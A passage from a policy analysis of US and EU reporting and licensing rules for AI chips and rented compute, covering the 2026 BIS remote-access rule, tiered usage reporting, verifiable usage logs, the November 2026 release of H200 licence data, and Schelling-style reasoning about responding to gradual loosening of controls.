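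The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought chips for local customers and later rented them to covered companies above the threshold, the operator would need a licence for the change of use, even if someone else had imported the chips. Suppliers must warn their buyers about this requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

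Suppliers must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, which should establish whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement extends to a tenant from elsewhere if it trains or supplies models for a user in China. A start-up in Singapore could therefore count towards the threshold because of its clients.

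Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise they may face export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant". A&O Shearman suggests reading it as more than 12,000,000 TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that important questions remain about which arrangements qualify for the transition period.

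BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in online shops or posts on social media. Covered companies must use the computing power only for that purpose, and the supplier must file details with BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. A cluster that ranked videos would lose the exception if it also trained a chatbot, but an inspector couldn't detect the change by counting its chips.

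### What BIS learns and what depends on "knowledge"

BIS will learn of large rentals from suppliers' or operators' licence applications, and of recommender systems from filings for the exception. Suppliers will also send it monthly reports of shipments to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, who need no licence under the new country controls if the supplier reports each delivery. According to a second analysis in the National Law Review (2026), these reports list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Suppliers must file them by the first business day of the following month.

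However, the monthly reports cover deliveries, and nobody has to report regularly the amount of computing power that covered companies rent below the threshold. The customer checks remain in the suppliers' files unless BIS asks for them. If Chinese rentals at a site rose from 100 to 700 H100s, BIS might not find out.

Above the threshold, much depends on what the supplier "knows" at the time of the transaction. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that if a data centre withholds information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first, so suppliers do not benefit from not asking.

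That presumption is most useful when a data centre is buying chips. Once it stops buying, no supplier risks losing a sale, though the chips may run for years. The operator must still get a licence if the chips' use changes, but the rule sets no schedule for checking whether it has changed.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. National Law Review concludes that the text doesn't apply to computing power rented from an American facility. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia might therefore look for a provider in Texas, and section 744.24 wouldn't require anyone to report the rental.

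### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to this widely cited guidance and says it is unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises every part of the rule.

BIS had supported a bill to settle the question, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 statute to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

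BIS asked for new powers, which suggests that it doubted its existing ones. In the rule's defence, most of section 744.24 regulates the export of hardware according to its expected use, which BIS has long done for other goods. This defence is fairly strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve Chinese tenants, but weaker when the chips are already installed and only the tenant changes. BIS classifies such a change as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips stay with the same owner in the same building. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

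If a court or a later administration accepted only the narrower reading, BIS would lose much of its information about changes after delivery. The rule's origins also make its future harder to predict. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

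### Earlier reporting designs in Washington and Brussels

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to record each customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and verify the beneficial owners. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal would have covered chips inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out.

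In September 2024, BIS proposed a different kind of report, from American developers and owners of large clusters. A company would have had to report each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same duty would have applied to clusters with fast internal networks and a peak above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. BIS would then have sent the company questions about matters such as security and safety test results, to be answered within 30 days.

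Both proposals drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before BIS had finalised either proposal. The customer identification plan also rests on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so BIS could still revive the plan, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

The European Union already requires developers to report large models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers will usually know from their training plans that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, so the notice may be due before the training run ends. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it.

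The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and classify a model that nobody reported to it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. But the compute figure comes from the developer, and no data centre has to confirm it. The duty to notify applies only to models put on the European market, so the Commission might not hear about a model that a company trained elsewhere for its own use.

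| Design | Who reports | What | When | How the authority checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | suppliers and data centre operators | access above 12,000,000 TPP, or recommender use | before a delivery or change of use | licence review, requests for customer checks |
| US customer identification, proposed January 2024 | cloud providers and resellers | foreign customers' identity, some large training runs | yearly certificate, 15 days for a training run | compliance reviews by the Commerce Department |
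| US developer reports, proposed September 2024 | developers and cluster owners | runs above 10^26 operations, clusters above 10^20 a second | quarterly, with plans for six months ahead | follow-up questions |
| EU notification | developers | models above 10^25 FLOP | once per model, within two weeks | documents, model evaluations, fines |

None of the four would show how close a user was to a limit. The September 2024 proposal came closest to providing an early warning because it would have required companies to report plans, but a company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would have had nothing to report.

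### Reports at several levels below the limit

The AI Diffusion Rule included a licence exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, explains that buyers had to notify BIS when they reached that limit. The text of the exception published by BIS shows that buyers also had to certify before each sale that they hadn't yet reached it. BIS would therefore have received a buyer's notification only once the buyer had used its whole allowance.

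If providers had to report at 50, 75 and 90 percent of a limit, an agency would learn much earlier that a customer was approaching it. If the limit were 12,000,000 TPP for one customer, including all its subsidiaries, the provider would have to report when the customer passed about 379, 569 and 683 H100s. Each report would include the customer's ultimate parent, the current amount of compute, the date, the purpose and the growth expected over the next six months.

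In an invented example, a Chinese-owned company rents 300 H100s in January at a data centre with several thousand. Its use grows by 10 percent a month until November, when it stops growing at 740.

| Month | H100s rented | Share of limit | Report with three levels | Report with one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 300 | 40 percent | none | none |
| April | 399 | 53 percent | 50 percent passed | none |
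| August | 585 | 77 percent | 75 percent passed | none |
| October | 707 | 93 percent | 90 percent passed | none |
| November and after | 740 | 98 percent | none | none |

If reports were due only at the limit, the agency would never hear of this customer. With three reporting levels, it learns of the rental in April. By August it can calculate the growth rate from the two reported amounts and expect the customer to reach the limit in a little under three months. When no report follows October's, the agency can infer that the customer stopped expanding its rental at between 90 and 100 percent of the limit, provided that the operator is reporting honestly. The customer has done nothing wrong, but it can complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP roughly every month, so the agency may want to consider whether the limit is set correctly.

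The provider should also report when use falls back below a level, or the agency will overestimate how much customers are using. To avoid a stream of notices about a customer who moves between 49 and 51 percent, the rule could require a new report only after use has fallen below, say, 45 percent.

Some customers will stop at 49 percent of their permitted computing power to avoid attention, giving up about half of it. Under a single threshold, they could use almost all of it without a report.

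Splitting a rental between providers is a bigger problem. If the company rented 300 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, it would have 900, but each provider would see only 40 percent of the limit and report nothing. Section 744.24 has the same weakness because it counts access at one data centre or linked group. The three sites might count as linked if the customer connected them for a single job, but each provider would need to know about the other two.

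The remedy is for every provider to report covered customers above a much lower level, and for the agency to add up the reports by ultimate parent. If the reporting level were 10 percent of the limit, or about 76 H100s, a customer would need at least eleven providers to exceed the limit without appearing in any report. The totals are reliable only if providers have correctly identified each customer's ultimate parent, so customer identification has to come before tiered reporting.

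Levels such as 50 or 90 percent of a cap are less useful once a training run is under way. A run that takes 30 days to reach a cap passes 50 percent on day 15 and 90 percent on day 27, so a monthly report could arrive after the run has finished. For training caps, the developer should declare the planned size before the run starts, as the September 2024 proposal would have required for very large runs. The levels can then apply to the planned size, and the agency can compare the plan with the chip time used.

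### Usage logs and what they prove

A usage log could provide that comparison. For each job, the data centre's system would record the chips used, the customer's account, the start and end times and the number of chip-hours. It would sign each entry with a secret key and include a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later deleted or altered an entry, the codes would no longer match.

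The signature shows that nobody has changed the log since the system wrote it, but not that the entry was true when written or that the log includes every job. To check for missing jobs, an auditor can compare the log with the site's capacity. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the log assigns 650,000 to customers and 40,000 to repairs and idle time, 30,000 are missing. At half the chips' peak speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the level at which the MIRI draft starts requiring approval.

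An operator could hide the gap by recording the 30,000 chip-hours as idle. If an idle H100 draws half a kilowatt less than a busy one, the false entry would leave 15 megawatt-hours unexplained. That is about 2 percent of the month's electricity, so a power meter alone might not show whether the entry was false.

Baker and colleagues describe technical layers of verification that would provide stronger evidence. A chip could log traces of its own activity, and devices on the network could check whether the data that chips exchange matches the declared work. Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run on a separate cluster that both sides trust and check that the results match. Sensors would help establish whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done.

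Some of the security features are already common in AI chips, and operators could retrofit some network devices and sensors to existing hardware. The analysis is more difficult. Researchers still have to develop reliable ways to estimate how much power a given job should draw, and to recognise code or data designed to fool a check that repeats only part of the run.

Simpler software can sort jobs without reading their content. Large training runs tend to keep many chips busy at a steady rate and make them exchange data at regular intervals, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. This distinction is becoming less reliable because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to produce answers, which looks like ordinary use. A customer could also disguise the pattern with artificial traffic or pauses. The recommender exception needs a different distinction,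 since companies train recommender systems too.

Even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 clusters, ten of which are running undeclared training. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful clusters would flag nine violators and about 50 others, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. An agency could use such results to choose which customers to question, but they would be poor grounds for cutting off anyone's access.

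### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep their use of computing power confidential. A competitor could use a developer's monthly chip-hours to guess when its next model was due. Detailed logs might reveal the developer's training methods, and a foreign government might learn from them which hospitals, banks or ministries depend on a particular data centre.

These concerns apply much more to the content of a job than to its size. A provider can report a customer's owner and total TPP without looking at any code or data, and it already needs the TPP figure for its invoices. The levels also keep small customers, such as a university with 20 chips, out of the reports. Baker and colleagues similarly propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and using methods that show whether a declaration is correct without revealing the underlying data.

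Ownership information is harder to obtain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the details the November rule requires, especially when a tenant serves customers of its own. The burden is mostly temporary because operators can require disclosure in new contracts, but they may have to renegotiate with existing tenants within the 90 days or end the service.

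The chip industry objects that customers will distrust American hardware if it monitors them. When the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, it warned that unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). This argument would apply more strongly to chips that log their own activity. It hardly applies to reports that a cloud provider compiles from its billing records, because those require no change to the chips.

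Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. An agency that knew about every large customer's computing use could leak this information or use it to favour some companies. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting monitoring devices carefully and, where a device can also shut down chips, suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. For ordinary usage reports, an agency could store customers' names separately from their usage figures and let officials connect the two only when a customer passes a reporting threshold.

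## Making a government's own loosening visible

Audits and usage reports show a government what companies do with their chips. Somebody also has to watch the government, because it can let more chips through simply by granting more licences, and in the United States those licences are confidential.

Published rule changes are much easier to follow than license approvals. On 13 January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the new policy on the H200 and explained what applicants would have to show. By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese buyers. The public didn't learn that number until 19 November, after a congressional committee voted to release it.

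### What the law keeps confidential

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to withhold licence applications, licences and decisions from the public. The commerce secretary may release them if he determines that this is in the national interest, but a freedom-of-information request cannot force him to.

Congress has better access. The chairman and the senior minority-party member of a committee with jurisdiction can each request any licence file, so the opposition doesn't need a majority to find out what officials are approving. Two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement, the senior Democrats on the two responsible committees, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, wrote to BIS for information about the decision (Yang, 2025, *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*). But members may not pass on confidential files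 unless the full committee determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

The statute requires the president to notify both committees of changes to the regulations in advance and explain the reasons, but it sets no minimum notice period. The duty doesn't cover individual licences, letters to single companies or decisions to stop enforcing a rule. The April 2025 letter that halted H20 sales became public because Nvidia disclosed it to investors.

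### The release of 19 November 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power to publish details of the H200 licences. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Act.

The main document was a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, covering the period since December 2025. The approvals covered 21 licence applications, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips.

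The committee highlighted four buyers, and Hindustan Times (2026) lists two more and gives most of the split between suppliers.

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none | 75,000 |
| Baidu | no split given | no split given | 43,000 |
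| BYD | no split given | no split given | 4,000 |
| Others | no split given | no split given | about 358,000 |

Six of these approvals are for about 75,000 chips each, and together they make up half of the total. They cover four companies and two suppliers and are unlikely to match so closely by chance, so BIS probably limited each buyer to 75,000 chips from each supplier. Because the January rule contains no such ceiling, officials could double the largest licences by raising the ceiling to 150,000, without changing the regulations.

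The summary marked every approved licence "approved, not shipped", which was out of date when the public read it 192 days after the summary's date, because shipments had begun by July. Congress knew more than the public in the meantime. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that month that his department had given Congress a confidential list. Reuters had found out in May that about ten Chinese firms had approval to buy the H200, so the public learned the policy's direction from a leak six months before the release showed its size.

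### How much computing power BIS approved

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The MI325X has about 20,900, based on AMD's advertised speeds, which is just under the January rule's threshold of 21,000. Press accounts attribute roughly 250,000 of the approved chips to Nvidia and 225,000 to AMD. They don't break down the other 405,000, so the total computing power can only be given as a range. The last row gives CNAS's January estimate of what the rule's 50 percent volume limit allowed.

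| | H200s | MI325Xs | Aggregate TPP | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, if the other 405,000 are H200s | 655,000 | 225,000 | 15.0 billion | 950,000 |
| Approved, if the other 405,000 are MI325Xs | 250,000 | 630,000 | 17.1 billion | 1,080,000 |
| Allowed by the volume limit, as estimated by CNAS | 850,000 | about 31,000 | 14.1 billion | 890,000 |

Counted in chips, the approvals come to slightly less than CNAS's estimate. By TPP, they are 7 to 22 percent above it.

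The difference between the two chips matters more, because the volume limit applies to each chip separately. BIS approved no more than 655,000 H200s, well within the 850,000 that CNAS thought permissible. But applying the same method to CNAS's figure for AMD's sales gives a limit of only about 31,000 MI325Xs. The AMD approvals for Tencent, ByteDance and Didi alone total about seven times that.

This doesn't show that anybody broke the rule. CNAS relied on an outside estimate of AMD's sales, which may be far too low. Still, AMD would have needed to ship 450,000 MI325Xs for use in the United States to justify 225,000 for China. The limit applies to chips shipped, and AMD may never ship all the chips it has licences for. BIS can also approve exceptions, and it may have granted some licences before the rule took effect. AMD says it complies with US export control laws.

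AMD and BIS should know the answer, because the rule makes each exporter prove that it is within the limit. The committee could ask for that proof and publish a single number, AMD's American sales of the chip. Until then, outsiders can say only that the AMD approvals look large, based on a weak estimate.

### Was one in four strict or generous?

BIS approved 25.5 percent of the chips companies asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took this as evidence that officials weren't approving everything, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But Meeks thought BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

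The percentage isn't enough to determine this, because some of the remaining 2.56 million chips may have been in applications that BIS hadn't decided. If 2 million of them were still pending on 11 May, for example, BIS would have approved 61 percent of the chips it had ruled on.

The approved share of requested chips also depends on how many chips applicants request. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and received 75,000. Excluding Alibaba raises the overall approval share to 32 percent. A company that expected a cut could request ten times what it needed, and officials who granted a tenth would look strict while meeting its full need.

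Eastland and Ford also say that Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for. An automated J News Network report mentions an Nvidia application of 19 December 2025 for 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone. Both accounts can be true if Nvidia later replaced that application with a smaller one. In that case, the approval share depends on whether BIS counts the first request.

The sharpest criticism was about who the buyers were. McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Four listed companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent, but only Tencent, with 17 percent, was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had briefly added the other three in February before withdrawing the list, and it included them again in June. BIS therefore didn't overlook a formal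 listing for those three, but the February episode had given it a fairly clear warning.

BIS replied that it had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about these licences, including rejections, and that the January rule had added national security requirements. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions, and that the company had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Neither addressed how BIS chose the quantities.

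### An index that outsiders could keep

Because a single release can't show whether licensing is becoming looser, someone has to record the same few quantities regularly and compare them with a fixed baseline, such as their values on the day the January rule took effect.

| Indicator | Latest public figure | How often a figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest chip under case-by-case review | TPP below 21,000 | with every rule change |
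| Approval share | 25.5 percent of chips sought | once, in November 2026 |
| Approved total | 879,868 chips by 11 May 2026 | once, in November 2026 |
| Shipped total | $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in three months | quarterly, in revenue rather than chips |
| Waiting time | "more than half a year", according to Nvidia | no regular figure for AI chips |
| End-use checks | none for AI chips in China | yearly total for all goods |
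| Enforcement cases | individual penalties and charges | whenever officials announce one |

An observer should calculate the approval share from decided applications and weight it by TPP:

approval share = TPP approved ÷ (TPP approved + TPP denied + TPP returned without action)

"Returned without action" means BIS sends an application back without deciding it. If the formula left out returned applications, officials could raise the approval share by returning weak applications instead of denying them. The index should also include the approved total, because it doesn't depend on how much applicants exaggerate.

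Shorter waits for approval can be an early sign of looser practice. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. This seems to conflict with Nvidia's account of a long review. Trump announced the policy on 8 December, so BIS took at most 154 days to decide any application filed after that and approved by 11 May. Nvidia may also have been counting later steps. The filing and decision dates of the 21 applications would show how long BIS took.

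Enforcement figures are the hardest to interpret. Fewer penalties could mean that fewer companies are breaking the rules or that officials have stopped looking for violations, and a case often takes years to become public. By contrast, BIS promptly publishes additions to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) counts 82 additions in March 2025 and describes other changes over the following year as comparatively limited, with one significant exception.

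BIS makes its own licensing look strict by using a narrow indicator. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, whereas BIS granted only 16 new ones from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025. That is a very large drop even allowing for the shorter period, but the figures leave out how many companies applied and don't cover Chinese companies that aren't on the list. An observer who tracked only Entity List licences would have seen a tightening just before BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for China.

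### What BIS has the staff to do

In the early 2020s BIS had about 600 employees and received around 40,000 licence applications a year for goods of every kind. It carried out between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks a year, or one for every 27 to 40 applications. In these checks, an official visits a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. About a dozen specialised officers abroad handled many of the checks, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

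The H200 programme is comparatively small, so BIS could visit every approved buyer once a year with perhaps a few dozen inspections. Checking a random sample of 300 servers would detect most losses of 1 percent or more. But China's commerce ministry arranges the visits there and can delay them. Since 2022, BIS's policy has been to restrict trade with a company if its government blocks a check for 60 days, and to consider adding the company to the Entity List after another 60. The index should include checks that BIS requested but couldn't make, since a growing backlog would mean that BIS was licensing chips it couldn't track.

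The other figures would take little work to produce. BIS had already summarised the 21 applications for Congress, and it could publish totals from its own records without inspectors.

### Annual reports under the 2025 transparency law

Congress already requires an annual report on export licence applications under the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which Trump signed on 19 August 2025. The report goes to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. For each application, it must give the applicant, item, end user and location, estimated value, decision and submission date. It must also list the date, place and result of end-use checks.

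The first report was due within a year, if appropriations allowed. The confidentiality requirement covers everything except the aggregate statistics, so the public can't easily tell whether the reports are complete.

Even a complete report would probably have missed most of the H200 approvals. The law covers buyers in arms-embargoed countries only if they are also on BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. The Pentagon's list doesn't count, so the report would have to include approvals for Tencent or Alibaba only if BIS had put the company on one of its own lists. The reports also don't cover unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies, as ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* points out.

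The required details aren't quite sufficient either. The report needn't include the date of the decision, so Congress couldn't calculate waiting times. It gives a sale's value but not the number of chips or their TPP, so a price cut could make growing exports look flat. The report would be a usable index if it added these three details and covered every application to send AI chips to China.

A yearly schedule is also slow. Suppose officials became generous enough to raise the average monthly total by one standard deviation. A cumulative sum on monthly reports would take about ten months to detect the change, while annual totals would typically take a year and a half to two years, plus the time BIS takes to write the report.

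### Notice before the licence

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require notice to Congress before chips are exported. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 19 December 2025. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied the same day to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. As introduced, the notice requirement covered sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

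Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the approved version would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. Forkast reported that by July the bill was part of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill and would have given Congress 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking a licence. It had not become law by early December.

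The notice matters more for detection than the power to block does. Twenty-one applications in about five months would have meant around four notices a month, few enough for committee staff to read easily. Staff could have kept a running total and noticed the repeated figure of 75,000 while BIS was still deciding other applications.

The public might not see notices sent to Congress, though, because the committee would have to vote before publishing them if the confidentiality provision applied. Unless Congress provided for revisions, a trigger fixed at the H20's performance would cover more and more ordinary chips over time, as happened with the computer notices of the 1990s.

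### Publishing totals with a delay

The public could learn most of what it needs without seeing individual licences. BIS could publish figures for each destination 45 days after each quarter. These would show the aggregate TPP that companies sought and how much of it BIS approved, denied, returned or left pending, along with the amount shipped and the median waiting time. Everything in the May summary would then have been public by 14 August, 97 days earlier than it was. BIS could add the buyers' names after a year.

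The commerce secretary can already do this by determining that it is in the national interest. A statutory duty would be safer, because a later secretary could stop just as easily and would be most tempted to do so during a gradual loosening.

Aggregation gives companies limited protection because Nvidia and AMD made almost all of the chips in question. If BIS published one total for both, AMD could subtract its own licences and work out Nvidia's. Statistical agencies often suppress a figure when so few companies contribute to it. If the law let BIS do the same, BIS could leave the whole table blank, so Congress would have to explicitly require it to publish totals for AI chips.

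### Objections to disclosure

Companies fear for their reputations as well as their trade secrets. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) warned that if a confidential report leaked, a company could sue, but the damage to its reputation would already be done. Jones Day's *New Legislation Expected to Increase Congressional Oversight of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) advises companies to consider possible publicity when deciding whether to apply for a licence.

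The November release is weak evidence about how much harm disclosure does. AMD's shares fell 7.7 percent that day and Nvidia's 3.3 percent, but the Nasdaq also fell 2.2 percent. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* notes that AMD was the subject of two critical reports linked to a short seller on the same day. Delaying publication by a quarter would protect most information about current orders, and Nvidia already tells investors roughly how much it earns from these sales. Jones Day's advice suggests that disclosure could also affect the index, because if publicity deters doubtful applications, the approval share will rise even though officials are no more generous.

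Governments also want flexibility in negotiations. The committee published its documents the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and a president may prefer to grant or withhold chips without announcing each step. Some deals might be impossible if both sides immediately had to defend them in public.

This secrecy hides little from China, however, because Beijing's planning agency approves every purchase and can keep its own count. Chinese companies may also have seen the licence terms months before American voters knew how many chips were involved. According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department shared its proposed licence conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia obtained edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that it isn't clear whether the department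 adopted any of the edits.

The risk of political use is harder to address. Mast released six-month-old figures when Nvidia was already under heavy criticism. His committee emphasised that the four buyers were on the Pentagon's list, though three were added after the approvals. He also said that applications named two companies he suspected of being smuggling fronts. Press accounts differ on whether he said BIS had approved sales to them. Officials who expect this treatment might refuse reasonable applications to avoid bad publicity.

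Publishing on fixed dates would give politicians less choice about timing, and a fixed format that included denials would make it harder for them to pick out only the embarrassing approvals. In this case the release at least had bipartisan support, since Meeks backed it. He is in line to lead the committee when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). He could then seek a vote on releasing the licence decisions made since 11 May, which would let outsiders compare two periods for the first time.

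## What should follow a warning

Knowing that a limit has moved doesn't oblige anyone to act. Congress received a justification for each of the later increases in the old MTOPS limit on computers, and it let them all take effect. People who would have opposed the whole change may decide each time that the latest step isn't worth opposing.

### Why each step is easier to accept than to resist

Strategists call this way of advancing "salami tactics", because the salami disappears one thin slice at a time. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling compares it to a child told by his parents to stay out of the water. The child dips his feet in, stands up, and then wades a little deeper, and no move is much worse than the one before.

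Schelling argues that almost every commitment has a level below which nobody enforces it. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. If no sharp line separates such an incident from an invasion, an opponent can start small and increase the pressure gradually.

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, turns this into a simple model. A rival accepts a step if:

r > v × (i + x)

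Here r is the loss from resisting, v is the chance that resistance undoes the step, i is the loss from the step itself, and x is the loss the rival expects from later steps.

In an invented example, a treaty member exceeds its chip limit in ten small steps, each of which reduces its partners' security by 4 units. Resisting reduces their security by 10 units, because it disrupts trade and puts inspections at risk. Resistance has an 80 percent chance of success early on, but only a 20 percent chance once all the chips are installed.

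| What the partners are deciding on | Loss at stake | Chance of undoing it | Expected saving | Cost of resisting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first step alone | 4 | 80 percent | 3.2 | 10 | accept |
| the first step, with nine more expected | 40 | 80 percent | 32 | 10 | resist |
| all ten steps, afterwards | 40 | 20 percent | 8 | 10 | accept |

The partners should resist at the first step if they see at least a 24 percent chance that the other nine steps will follow. A running total from a fixed baseline makes a pattern easier to recognise while resistance is still worthwhile, although the partners can't infer the member's intentions from it.

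Maass illustrates the model with two territorial cases, the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine, so they offer little evidence that it applies to technology. The model also assumes two rivals, whereas a government that relaxes its own export controls may not be planning further steps. Still, legislators who dislike the relaxation face a similar calculation, since a fight with the executive is politically damaging and one modest relaxation does little harm.

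Maass favors preventing a step over threatening military retaliation after it. This approach suits chips because a government can easily withhold them but can rarely recover them after export.

### When a trigger is believable

If the partners announce a trigger before the first step, the growing member has to decide whether to set it off. Schelling distinguishes deterrence from "compellence", which means making an opponent do something. To deter, a government sets a trigger and waits. To make an opponent retreat, it has to move first, set a deadline and specify how far the opponent must go. Telling a member to stop at 60 percent of the cap is therefore a much simpler demand than telling it to give up some of its chips.

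Suppose each step is worth 4 units to the member, and the treaty's response to each step is to suspend chip deliveries, a loss of 6 units for the member. The member will stop once it thinks a suspension is more than two-thirds likely.

The member won't believe that its partners would carry out a response that does them 10 units of harm and prevents only 3.2. The partners could stake their reputation on responding when the trigger is met, but losing that reputation would have to harm them by more than 6.8 units. They could instead choose a milder response. If it did them 2 units of harm and had a 60 percent chance of undoing the step, it would prevent 2.4 units on average, so they would have a reason to use it.

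Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), recommends milder threats for anything that happens by degrees. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt both sides. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of the money is easier to believe, and the first few cuts make later ones more credible. Mild pressure can also make the other side retreat. When French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 and refused to leave, President Truman stopped their supplies until they withdrew.

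Vague terms make a threat less credible. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It hadn't fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it later added or subtracted anything. Without an agreed baseline, a trigger for chip controls or compute caps would have the same flaw.

A threat can also fail because few governments care enough to carry it out. Roberts (2001) observes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's breaches of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

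### Violations and lawful decisions

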